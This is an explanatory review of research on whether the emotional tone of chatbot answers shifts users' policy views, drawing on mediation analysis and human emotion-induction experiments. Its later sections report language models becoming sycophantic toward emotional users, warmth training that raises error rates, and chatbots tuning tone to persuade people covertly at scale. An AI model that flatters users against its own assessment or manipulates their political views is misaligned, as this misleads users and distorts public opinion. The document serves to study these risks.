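# Emotional tone in AI answers and its effect on users' policy preferences

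## What emotional tone is and how it could reach a policy preference

Emotional tone is the feeling conveyed by a text's wording, as distinct from the claims it makes and the side it takes. Aristotle counted stirring an audience's feelings among the means of persuasion, and politicians and advertisers have long relied on it. Chatbots now answer political questions too. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write more of it, and each of their answers has some tone, even if it is flat. That tone could change which policies a reader supports, apart from the effect of the answer's facts and arguments. Whether it does is a narrower question than whether chatbots persuade people, and it is harder to test.

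Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her city should cap rents. It might write:

> A cap would help people who already have a lease. Some landlords would sell up, which would leave fewer flats for people still looking. The city should vote the cap down.

Or it might write:

> Sure, a cap would help people who already have a lease. But some landlords would sell up, leaving fewer flats for people still looking, and that is infuriating. The city must vote this wretched cap down.

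Both answers make the same three claims, which may or may not be true of a given city. They also take the same stance, or position on the question at issue, since both oppose the cap. Almost the only difference is tone, though "infuriating" arguably also implies that the outcome is unjust, so tone and content are not fully separate even here. The tenant's policy preference is how far she supports or opposes the cap, which a researcher would usually ask her to rate on a scale.

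Researchers mainly describe emotions either as discrete categories, such as anger, fear and joy, or as positions on continuous dimensions. The chief dimensions are valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Anger, for example, is negative and high in arousal. Writing conveys valence better than arousal. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Licht (2026) compares how two groups of coders rated 627 speech segments from the Canadian House of Commons, one using transcripts and the other video. The groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71 for valence but only 0.12 for arousal. The arousal people perceive in a typed answer may therefore differ from what they would perceive in a spoken one.

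It also matters what an emotion is about. If the tenant gets angry at what the cap would do to people looking for a flat, her anger is integral, meaning it concerns what she is judging. If she is still angry about a parking ticket, her anger is incidental, because its cause has nothing to do with rents. A chatbot's tone could produce either kind. A reader who finds the second answer hectoring may get angry at the chatbot, and that anger is incidental to the cap.

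### Three paths from tone to preference

Say the tenant likes the cap less after the indignant answer than she would have after the calm one. The simplest explanation, the emotional route, is that the answer made her angry and the anger lowered her support. Psychologists have several theories of how a felt emotion alters a judgement, but all of them require the reader to feel something, and readers often don't. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, gave readers 1,000 short arguments, 800 of which LLMs had reworded to carry emotion, and asked which emotion they felt most strongly. Readers reported any emotion in only about half of cases.

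Tone can affect people more in a live conversation. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with a bot that asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. Bots that wrote pessimistically left people feeling worse than bots that wrote optimistically, by 1.85 points on a valence scale.

Tone could also change how far the tenant trusts the claims, or how closely she examines them, whatever she feels. People found the pessimistic charity bots slightly less trustworthy and less competent. In the argument study, where every original argument contained a fallacy, readers spotted one in about 91% of the originals and 86% of the reworded versions, and their score for naming the right fallacy fell by 14.5%. Yet they found the reworded arguments only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing (a standard deviation measures how much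 people's answers differ). Emotional wording seems to have made readers less likely to notice fallacies without persuading many of them. Tone can also put readers on guard. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), an experiment on chatbot feedback outside politics, found that people felt their freedom was more threatened by blunt feedback than by polite feedback.

The remaining possibility is that the claims changed along with the tone. This is the information route, in which a message influences people through its claims and arguments. The rent-control pair rules it out only because someone wrote both versions to make the same claims. Real models do not separate tone from content so neatly. Genç and colleagues instructed their pessimistic bots to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, and their "emotional" bots to tell personal stories where the "rational" ones cited statistics. People who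 talked to a gloomy bot therefore read some different content, in addition to a gloomier version of the same content. Even when instructed to preserve an argument's reasoning, models did so in only 89% of the cases that Chen and colleagues checked.

The user's mood can also change the substance of an answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) looks at posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. When the user also described a feeling, all seven models became more likely to clear the user of blame in cases where the models' own independent evaluations had found the user at fault.

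### Splitting the effect

Researchers who want to know how much of an effect runs through emotion use mediation analysis. Its basic formula is:

**total effect = direct effect + a × b**

Here *a* is the effect of tone on the felt emotion, and *b* is the effect of that emotion on the preference. Suppose readers rate both their anger and their support for the cap from 0 to 100. If the indignant wording raises anger by 10 points on average, and each point of anger lowers support by 0.2, the emotional route accounts for 10 × (−0.2) = −2 points. If support falls by 5 points in total, the other 3 are the direct effect. The name "direct" is slightly misleading because this effect includes everything that bypasses the measured emotion, including lost trust and any claims that changed with the tone.

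In symbols, let *T* be the tone (1 for indignant, 0 for calm), *M* the felt emotion and *Y* the preference. The usual method fits two equations, with *e* standing for whatever each one leaves unexplained:

*M* = constant + *aT* + *e*₁

*Y* = constant + *c′T* + *bM* + *e*₂

The direct effect is *c′*, and the total is *c′* + *ab*. These formulas hold when both relations are linear and emotion has the same effect on the preference under either tone. A more general definition applies to one reader at a time. *Y*(1, *M*(1)) is the tenant's view after the indignant answer, with the emotion that answer causes. *Y*(1, *M*(0)) is her view after the same indignant answer if she instead had the emotion the calm answer would have caused. The difference between them is the effect that occurs through emotion, but nobody can observe *Y*(1, *M*(0)).

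*Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) analyzes data from an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay. A news story that stressed the costs of immigration and pictured a Mexican immigrant raised the probability that a reader wanted less immigration by 0.195. About 54% of that effect (0.105) ran through anxiety, and the remaining 0.090 did not. Because the opinions were in ordered categories, the straight-line assumption fails, and simply multiplying *a* by *b* gave 0.347, more than the whole effect. The stories also differed in content, so the case illustrates how to split an effect but doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

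The weak point is *b*. Random assignment establishes the total effect and *a*, because chance alone decides which answer each person reads, but it doesn't establish *b*. The experimenter chose the tenant's answer but not how angry she got. People who anger easily may differ in their politics from people who don't, in which case anger and opinion would be correlated even if neither affected the other. In the immigration case, a fearful temperament or a conservative outlook could have raised both anxiety and opposition. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that researchers can recover the split if the felt emotion is as good as random among people who got the same message and share the same measured background. No data can confirm that assumption, but researchers can calculate how badly it would have to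 fail to change the result. For the immigration result, a correlation of 0.43 between the unexplained parts of anxiety and of opinion would reduce the emotional share to zero.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out two other problems. A measured emotion gets credit for the effects of any unmeasured route that moves with it, and causation may run the other way. A reader who has just turned against the cap, for example, may report more anger because of it. Manipulating the emotion itself in a second experiment doesn't help much. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the message raises the emotion by 0.2 on average and the emotion raises support by 0.2 on average, yet the effect through emotion is −0.2. This happens because the emotion lowers support in most of the people whose feelings the message stirs. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*,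 likewise conclude that even experiments cannot remove some threats to claims about mediators.

In the charity study, each extra point of valence that people reported was associated with €0.52 more for the charity, out of a virtual €10. Valence was 1.85 points lower under the pessimistic bots, so the emotional route should have cut donations by about a euro, by a rough calculation that Genç and colleagues do not make. Donations under the pessimistic bots were, if anything, slightly higher. Some other route may have offset the effect of the lower mood. Or people in a good mood may simply be more generous, in which case the €0.52 difference is a poor guide to what changing someone's mood would do. Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave to relieve a bad mood, which would make *b* negative even though the correlation is positive. Their data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

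### Where a chatbot gets its tone

A model first learns to continue text of every kind, including angry text. Developers then have people rate or compare its answers and adjust the model towards the kind that raters prefer. If raters like warmth, the model gets warmer, even if no one intended it. The developer's instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message, also affect tone. Genç and colleagues changed the tone of OpenAI's GPT-4o with little more than a written role and lists of the kinds of word to use, and 88.6% of people in a separate check could tell whether they had met an optimistic or a pessimistic version. Some products also let users pick a style, or keep a memory of past conversations that can affect the tone of later ones. *Bias Beneath the Tone* (2025) cites a finding that changing a prompt's emotional framing, but not its content, can also make the reply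 more positive or more negative.

Models tend to sound upbeat by default. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models edited people's argumentative essays, they increased positive wording by 37–54% and wording associated with trust by 17–53%, while human revisers hardly changed either. So most users probably don't see the indignant rent-control answer by default. They are more likely to see it because a developer asked for that tone or because they were already angry themselves.

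### What an attitude experiment measures

Most evidence on political persuasion by chatbots comes from survey experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), each participant gets a random political issue and rates three statements about it from 0 to 100. The experiment then randomly assigns the model the participant talks to and the persuasive strategy it follows, among other things. Right after the conversation, the participant rates the same statements again. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adds a placebo group, some of whom watch a nonpolitical video, and compares their attitudes with those of people who talked to a chatbot about the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants. In both designs, the difference between groups measures the average total effect but doesn't show how the conversation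 changed people's attitudes.

It is also a weak guide to what people then do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), telling a chatbot to argue from information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign a petition.

A test of tone would randomly assign users a calm or an indignant answer and keep everything else the same. No published experiment appears to have done this with a chatbot's political answers. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an AI argued politics in an adversarial or a collaborative tone, but the task also changed, from a debate to a discussion. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) came closer to changing only the tone. Chen and Eger had GPT-4o rewrite written arguments in English and German, many from parliamentary debates, to evoke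 more or less emotion while keeping the meaning. People then compared each version with a rival argument for the same side. Their judgment of which was more convincing stayed the same in 54–62% of cases, depending on the dataset. When it changed, more emotion helped the argument more often than it hurt in the parliamentary material, but hurt more often in a set of German arguments on topics that called for factual evidence. The study did not measure whether people changed their minds about a policy, and its participants were not talking to a chatbot.

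With the direct test missing, people who study the question lean on neighbouring evidence and disagree about what it implies:

- Emotions that a message or an experimenter induces change policy attitudes, so a tone that readers actually feel should move them.
- A chatbot's tone can itself shift policy views, through feeling or through trust.
- Information does the persuading, and tone matters mainly when it brings different claims with it.
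- The danger lies less in a chatbot that stirs up anger than in one that sides with the anger a user already has.
- Whatever happens in a survey may fade in ordinary use, where *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that covert arguments about a universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, against 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

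## The view that induced emotions change policy attitudes

Long before chatbots could answer policy questions, psychologists were making people angry, afraid or sad and then asking them about public policy. In many of these experiments, the emotion changed people's answers. Jennifer Lerner, a psychologist who ran several of them, told a radio programme carried by the South Dakota public broadcaster SDPB that most people think their policy preferences are well-formed beliefs tied to their core values. Her research suggests that those preferences depend a good deal on what people have just seen or heard, "especially information that is emotionally evocative".

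If emotions change policy attitudes, a tone that stirs emotions should change those attitudes too. Experiments that induce an emotion test the effect of emotions on attitudes, which is *b* in the mediation formula. They test it better than studies that only measure who got angry, because the experimenter randomly assigns who gets the task meant to cause anger. They don't measure how much emotion a chatbot's answer would stir.

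### What the theories predict

The theories differ on how an emotion affects a judgement. A plan to deport immigrants who have no valid visa illustrates this.

According to the simplest theory, affect as information, people judge a thing partly by how they feel while thinking about it. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who developed the theory in the 1980s, argued that people often mistake a feeling caused by something else for a reaction to the thing they are judging. In their best-known study, they telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. Those called on rainy days reported less satisfaction with their lives, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather.

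This theory could predict either more or less support for deportation. A voter in a bad mood should like a deportation plan less if she asks herself how she feels about the plan, but more if she asks herself how she feels about immigration. The theory predicts more clearly that the effect should vanish when she realises where her mood came from. Later evidence has weakened the theory's founding example, though. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, looked at more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and how satisfied people were with their lives.

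A similar dispute concerns elections. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Evaluations of Government Performance*, estimated that a win by the local college football team in the ten days before an election gave the incumbent party an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote. In a related survey, making people aware of the source of their feelings reduced the influence of sports results on their opinions, as Schwarz and Clore would expect. Fowler and Montagnes (2015), in *College Football, Elections, and False-Positive Results in Observational Research*, think the football effect was probably due to chance. They found it was stronger in counties where people cared less about college football and absent for the more popular professional league. Even if the effect were real, it would concern votes for incumbents, which can change without any change in voters' policy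 views.

Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that affect as information is wrong to treat all unpleasant feelings much alike, because two unpleasant emotions can push people in opposite directions. In their appraisal-tendency theory, each emotion involves a characteristic way of interpreting events, which people carry over to the next thing they judge. Angry people feel that someone is to blame, that the facts are certain and that they can do something about the situation. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control. An angry voter should therefore favour deportation, since it acts against people she can blame. A frightened voter should see more risk everywhere and want precautions, but the theory doesn't settle whether deportation counts as a precaution or a provocation.

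In gambling experiments, anger tends to make people take more risks and fear tends to make them take fewer, though results vary from task to task. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about language models, summarizes this human research.

Political scientists more often use affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000). The theory is mainly about when people rethink their views. Enthusiasm keeps them relying on habits such as party loyalty, while anxiety interrupts those habits and makes them look for information. An enthusiastic Republican would therefore take her party's line on deportation, while an anxious one would look into the issue and decide based on the evidence she found, so the theory doesn't predict which way anxiety will move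 her.

Early support for this view came from American election surveys, in which people who said a candidate made them anxious relied less on party loyalty when choosing how to vote. Ladd and Lenz (2008), in *Reassessing the Role of Anxiety in Vote Choice*, showed that two simpler explanations fit the same surveys. Anxiety about a candidate may just make people like the candidate less, or people who already dislike a candidate may say that the candidate makes them anxious. The claim that anxiety leads people to seek more information also has problems. In pooled studies, anxiety is associated with slightly more searching when people report their own habits, but not when researchers record what people look up.

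The remaining theory is that a message persuades better when it fits a person's mood. In *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2004) made people sad or angry, then gave them arguments for a tax rise that warned of either sad or infuriating consequences if the tax did not go up. Arguments tended to persuade better when they matched the mood, apparently because sad people expect more sad events and angry people expect more infuriating ones. An angry voter should therefore respond to an angering argument on either side of the deportation question, such as one about a crime an immigrant committed or one about officials who detained the wrong man. But these arguments differ in their claims as well as the feelings they evoke, as did the arguments about the tax. The experiment shows that a mood can make some content more persuasive, which is not quite the same as showing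 that tone persuades.

### Anger and fear after terrorist attacks

In the best-known test of appraisal-tendency theory, researchers asked people about deportation. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment run in the autumn of 2001, after the September 11 attacks, with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. The researchers induced fear in some people and anger in others, partly with real news stories about the attacks and their aftermath. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger lowered both. People who were already afraid or angry showed the same pattern.

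The induced emotions changed estimates of risk that were already very high. People put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60–80% of that gap.

The policy results also matched the theory's predictions. Anger increased support for deportation, while fear increased support for conciliatory measures. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry people generally favoured tougher policies than frightened people did. In a companion experiment on blame, reported in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that people offered more causes for the attacks after an anger prompt than after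 a sadness prompt. This fits the idea that anger makes people look for someone or something to hold responsible.

*Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) used survey data to separate the feeling of anxiety from the belief that terrorism is a serious threat. Anxious people were more averse to risk and less supportive of dangerous military action, while people who perceived a high threat wanted retaliation. Since nobody assigned anxiety at random, a cautious temperament could explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that the effect of a chatbot's alarmed tone would be hard to predict. An answer that warns of imminent danger conveys a belief about threat and may also cause anxiety, and the two effects could cancel out.

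Twenty years later, *Terrified or Enraged?* (Wayne, 2023) reported a much larger experiment, with 5,499 American adults. Wayne preregistered it, publishing her hypotheses before collecting the data. Most participants read an invented but realistic news report of an attack in the United States that killed at least two people. The attackers were either jihadists or white nationalists, and the victims were either shoppers or soldiers. Before answering questions about policy, some readers wrote down their thoughts on the article, while others wrote about aspects of terrorism that made them feel angry, afraid or reassured.

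Wayne's results support only part of the earlier story:

- Anger was the more common reaction. Among people who read about an attack and got no emotional prompt, 62% reported more anger than fear and 18% reported more fear than anger.
- Both the anger prompt and the fear prompt raised support for retaliation. The effect of fear was the clearer of the two. The effect of anger had a *p*-value of 0.079, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time if anger did nothing.
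- Neither prompt changed support for conciliation.
- Anger made people more likely to want retaliation as punishment (a coefficient of 0.137, against 0.056 for fear). Fear made them want to stop the attackers from striking again.

So fear did not make people gentler in Wayne's experiment, although it seemed to in 2001. The two experiments differ, however. Lerner and her colleagues compared frightened people with angry people, so fear could look conciliatory merely because it was less punitive than anger. Wayne compared each emotion with no prompt, and asked about a different kind of conciliation, concessions to terrorists. In both experiments, anger made people want to punish someone. Fear seems to lead people to support whatever looks safest, which can include a bombing raid.

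Another of Wayne's results fits less well with the idea that emotion mainly hardens partisans. Without a prompt, Democrats were the more retaliatory party after white nationalist attacks, and Republicans were after jihadist ones. The anger prompt cut this difference by more than half, from 0.72 to 0.33. Angry Democrats became more punitive towards jihadists, and angry Republicans treated white nationalists much as they treated jihadists. Anger about a shared target seems able to bring the parties closer, at least for a few minutes.

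Many of these experiments share a weakness in their method. To make people angry about terrorism, Wayne asked them to write about what angers them about it, which brings some considerations to mind and leaves others out. A person who has just spent several minutes describing murdered civilians has given herself arguments for retaliation, and no analysis can separate the effect of those thoughts from the effect of the anger.

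### Emotions that have nothing to do with the policy

Researchers can avoid this problem by inducing an incidental emotion, one unrelated to the policy. If anger about a parking ticket changes what someone thinks about welfare, the change can't be a response to an argument about welfare.

Small and Lerner (2008), in *Emotional Policy*, tested this view with a hypothetical welfare case. They induced sadness or anger unrelated to the claimant, then had participants decide how much assistance she should get. Anger lowered the amount and sadness raised it, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2009). Both emotions are unpleasant, so valence alone cannot explain the difference. Appraisal-tendency theory can, if angry people blame the claimant and sad people blame her circumstances. However, the study used only one hypothetical case, and deciding what one person should receive is not the same as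 supporting higher welfare spending.

Banks and Valentino, in *Emotional Substrates of White Racial Attitudes*, give a different account of what incidental anger does. They think people learn to associate an emotion with a set of beliefs, so that feeling the emotion later brings those beliefs to mind. They expected anger to activate what political scientists call symbolic racism, the belief that black Americans are worse off because they don't try hard enough. Anger should then change the views of people who hold that belief, but not the views of other people.

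Banks and Valentino ran their experiment in April 2008 with 243 white Americans. Participants first answered questions about their racial attitudes. A week later, some looked at a photograph of an angry, frightened or disgusted face and wrote about things that made them feel the same way, while a control group wrote about feeling relaxed. The task did not mention race or politics. Everyone then gave their views on five racial issues, including affirmative action, government assistance to black Americans and Martin Luther King Day, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 1.

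The equation they fitted, leaving out the control variables and the other emotions, was:

**opposition = constant − 0.15 × anger + 0.37 × racism + 0.32 × (anger × racism)**

Here *anger* is 1 for people who got the anger task and 0 for the relaxed group, and *racism* runs from 0 to 1. For someone at the top of the racism scale, the anger task raised opposition by 0.32 − 0.15 = 0.17, or 17 points on a 100-point scale. For someone at the bottom, it lowered opposition by 0.15, though this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two terms cancel near the middle of the scale. An experiment that reported only the average effect could therefore find none, even if anger raised opposition at one end of the scale and lowered it at the other.

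Fear had no such effect, and anger did not make people who favour small government any more opposed to these policies. The pattern is striking, but the main analysis used only 181 people spread over four groups. The difference between anger and fear, which the theory depends on, was significant only at the 10% level. Banks and Valentino checked that the task worked by having coders rate how much anger people expressed in their writing. Since the task told people to write about anger, the check mostly shows that they followed instructions.

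Disgust raised opposition among people who believed that black people are innately less able, though a national survey that Banks and Valentino also analyzed showed no link between disgust and that belief. Disgust effects in general warrant caution. A wave of experiments in the 2000s suggested that a bad smell or a bitter drink makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled the evidence in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* and found a small average effect, about 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Eleven research teams then repeated the bitter-drink experiment with more than 1,100 people, and Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) reported that the drink made no difference to moral judgement. The original experiments were not about anger or policy, but they too used small samples,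 induced an unrelated feeling and measured judgement straight afterwards, and their results mostly failed to replicate.

### A large test across many policies

*Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 9,000 Americans in total. In the first, in November 2024, some people watched serene landscapes set to peaceful music. Others watched people trapped in Californian wildfires, with a commentary that blamed government corruption and corporate greed. Each group then answered questions about trade, immigration, redistribution and democracy.

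Algan and colleagues express the effects as a share of the gap between Donald Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters. The negative treatment raised support for restrictive immigration policies by about 14% of that gap. If the two groups stood 40 points apart on a 100-point scale, that would be a shift of 5 to 6 points. Opposition to free trade rose by 15% of the gap and support for redistribution by 11%, so the treatment moved people to the right on immigration and to the left on redistribution. It did not make them more hostile to democracy.

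The positive treatment, by contrast, made people less gloomy about the effects of trade (by 42% of the gap) and of immigration (16%), but it did not change what they wanted the government to do about either. These percentages depend on the size of the gap, so even a tiny shift will look large on a question where the two camps hardly differ.

A second experiment, on climate change, separated the effects of anger and fear. One video showed desperate people caught in the fires and was meant to frighten viewers. Another added that the utility PG&E had failed to replace worn hooks on its power lines, which started the fire, and that the government had let companies off lightly. The angering video raised support for climate policies by 12% of the voter gap and willingness to take personal steps, such as eating less meat, by 24%. The frightening video changed neither. *The Rise of Anger* (2026),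 a later version of the same research, also reports that anger changes climate policy views and that fear has no detectable effect.

The negative video in Algan and colleagues' first experiment blamed corporate greed, and the redistributive policies that gained support included a higher minimum tax on corporations and a ban on price gouging. The experiment therefore does not fully isolate emotion, although Algan and colleagues argue that it does because the videos have nothing to do with the policies. People also answered an open question about each topic before they rated policies on it, and the question was worded positively, neutrally or negatively to match their video. Asked about trade in negative terms, 35% of those who gave a classifiable answer worried about relying on foreign goods and 34% said that China takes advantage of the United States. They then rated trade policy with those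 objections fresh in their minds. The angering video about climate also contains an accusation that the frightening video leaves out, so either the anger or the accusation could have changed people's views.

In the climate experiment, Algan and colleagues dropped 1,338 people who did not watch the whole video and another 528 who failed a check on it. If one video lost more viewers than another, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Their charts also use 90% confidence intervals, a looser standard than the usual 95%.

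Whatever the exact size of its effect, anger had no fixed political direction in these results. It pushed people towards restricting immigration, taxing corporations and cutting emissions, all of which act against somebody an angry person might blame. *The Rise of Anger* offers an explanation similar to the one Banks and Valentino give for racial policy, in which an emotional cue brings certain categories to mind and those categories determine how a person sees the issue. Someone who has just been thinking about people who do harm and get away with it may then think about a trade deal in those terms.

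Anger has less effect on attitudes towards democracy itself. Surveys link it to populist voting, but *Does Anger Drive Populism?* (2023) reports that anger has no separate effect on the populist vote share after controlling for other negative emotions and life satisfaction. A general sense of gloom explained the vote better. Evidence on anger after losing an election is mixed. Algan and colleagues cite Tilley and Hobolt (2024), who found that anger made the losing side less willing to accept the results of the Brexit referendum and Britain's 2019 election. *Angry losers* reports two preregistered experiments, around the American elections of 2022 and 2024, in which emotive reminders of defeat had no effect on losers' support for political violence or democratic norms.

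### Emotion in adverts and warnings

A chatbot's tone is more like the music behind a campaign advert than like an exercise that asks people to write about the angriest moment of their lives. For *Striking a Responsive Chord*, Brader (2005) made adverts for candidates in a Massachusetts primary and showed them to 286 people. He kept each spoken script the same and changed the music and pictures. An upbeat script came with or without stirring music and cheerful images, and a worrying script came with or without tense music and grim images.

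The cheerful cues made people more interested in the campaign and more willing to vote, and strengthened their existing preferences. The frightening cues made them less attached to those preferences and easier to persuade. Both results fit affective intelligence theory. This design comes closer than any other non-AI research on emotion to changing tone while keeping the claims fixed. But a picture of a drug deal carries information that a neutral picture doesn't, and people were choosing between candidates, many of whom they knew little about, not policies.

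Real adverts seem to do much less. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 adverts, most of them from the 2016 presidential race, in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an advert moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Adverts that attacked an opponent worked about as well as adverts that promoted a candidate. Critics of the emotional view often cite these results, which are weaker evidence against it than they appear. The comparison does not test emotional tone, because an attack can be calm and a promotion can be frightening. Also, most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Hillary Clinton by 2016. The study does give reason to doubt that a change in style will produce large shifts in a contest people already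 know well.

Warnings designed to frighten have a better record. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Most of the messages were about health risks such as smoking or sunburn, and they worked better when they also told people what to do about the danger. Here, too, the messages differed in content, since a frightening leaflet about lung cancer usually contains facts that a bland one leaves out. People also already want healthy lungs, so persuading them to protect their lungs is easier than persuading them to change sides on immigration.

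Algan and colleagues describe a study by Manzoni and colleagues (2024) in which sensational news about immigrants increased Italians' support for restrictive policies, even when the researchers also gave them statistics. The stories were frightening, but they also described crimes by immigrants, which bear directly on the policies. As Algan and colleagues point out, such a design cannot separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the story's content.

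### How strong the evidence is

Emotions affect some political outcomes more reliably than others. The evidence is best for perceptions of risk, which fear raises and anger lowers. There is also decent evidence that emotion affects what people do. Angry tweets from members of Congress and from voters get around 60% more retweets than tweets with no emotion, according to *The Rise of Anger*. But a retweet measures what people pass on, and most of them probably agreed with the tweet already. The evidence on policy preferences is weaker and depends on the emotion:

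| Induced emotion | Effect on policy preferences | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | More support for policies that punish or restrain whoever people blame | Moderate. The direction recurs across several experiments, but many of them also changed what people were thinking about |
| Fear | More retaliation in one large experiment, more conciliation in an older one, and no change on climate | Low |
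| Sadness | More generous welfare decisions | Low. It rests on a hypothetical case |
| Disgust | Possibly more opposition to racial policies among people with old-fashioned racist beliefs | Very low |
| Joy and calm | Little or none, though people see the effects of trade and immigration more favourably | Moderate |

A reasonable guess is that a strong induction of anger immediately shifts policy attitudes by an average of 10–15% of the gap between the two parties' voters. Effects on particular groups may be larger, as Banks and Valentino's figures suggest, but small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. How long the effects last is unknown, because Wayne, Algan and colleagues, and Banks and Valentino all measured policy views in the same session as the emotion. Anger usually fades quickly, but an attitude could outlast it if the person had voted, argued or committed herself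 in the meantime, a possibility none of these experiments tested.

A chatbot's answer would probably have a smaller effect, because it stirs less emotion. These experimenters used film, photographs and writing tasks to try to make people as angry or frightened as ethics boards allow. Readers of the emotionally reworded arguments in the study by Chen, Greschner and colleagues reported feeling any emotion only about half the time. If an indignant answer produced a quarter as much anger as the wildfire video, and the effect shrank in proportion, the answer would move views on immigration policy by 3–4% of the voter gap. An experiment would need thousands of participants to detect a shift that small.

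That estimate assumes that a chatbot's anger affects people in the same way as anger induced by a video, only more weakly, which may not be true. A video about a negligent power company makes viewers angry without connecting that anger to immigration, whereas an indignant answer about immigration also tells users whom to blame. Since anger seems to turn people against whoever they blame, such an answer could have more influence than its emotional force alone would suggest. But saying who is to blame is a claim, so some of that extra influence would come from the answer's content rather than its tone.

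## The view that a chatbot's tone can shift policy views

People who think a chatbot's tone can change policy views consider experiments with films and photographs a poor guide to what chatbots could do, and perhaps an underestimate. A video designed to anger people is the same for every viewer and ends after a few minutes, while a chatbot responds to what each user writes for as long as the user keeps writing. They also argue that tone can matter even when nobody gets angry or afraid. Making a model sound friendlier may make its answers less accurate, and a calm manner may make the model seem impartial.

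### Scale and invisibility

A chatbot can, to some extent, combine a good canvasser's responsiveness with a television presenter's reach. The canvasser softens her voice when she notices that a voter is upset, but she speaks to only a few dozen people a day, while the presenter speaks to millions without seeing any of them. If a tenant tells a chatbot that flat-hunting has worn her out, it can reply gently, and if she then turns sarcastic, it can drop the sympathy.

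Chatbots seem to be more persuasive in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking to a model changed people's views 41–52% more than reading a message the model had written, and 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But a chatbot in conversation can answer objections as well as adjust its tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

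Scale matters because a popular chatbot can take the same tone with everyone who asks about a topic, whereas differences in temperament among a thousand human canvassers partly cancel out. Suppose a chatbot's slightly alarmed tone about immigration raises users' support for restrictions by half a point on a 100-point scale. No user would notice, and an experiment with 1,000 people would almost certainly miss it, yet a shift of that size across an electorate could decide a close referendum.

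Small shifts in users' views add up only if most go in the same direction, and a chatbot that matches its tone to each user doesn't push everyone the same way. Adapting tone to many users mainly adds to the overall effect when somebody wants a particular outcome and lets the model find the tone that works on each person. Even that may achieve little in ordinary use, judging by the tiny effect of the covert arguments in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

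People recognize a strong tone when asked about it, as nearly nine in ten did with the optimistic and pessimistic charity bots, so the claim that nobody would notice is only partly right. A milder tone is harder to spot, because the tenant sees only the answer she got and has no calmer version to compare it with.

Auditors can compare chatbots' answers, and many of their tests measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of its own assessment. Most of these tests use the programming interface meant for developers, while the public mostly uses apps. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the two can give different results. Different tests can also give conflicting results. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in one test and the least sycophantic in another that covered the same models.

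### Warmth and wrong answers

The best evidence that changing a model's tone can change what it claims comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, giving them extra training on the rewritten replies so that they would pick up the warmer style. Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

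Both versions of each model then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4–35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training added 7.4 percentage points on average, and the increase depended on what else the user had written:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warm training (percentage points) |
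|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an expression of anger or happiness | No clear difference from the question alone |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
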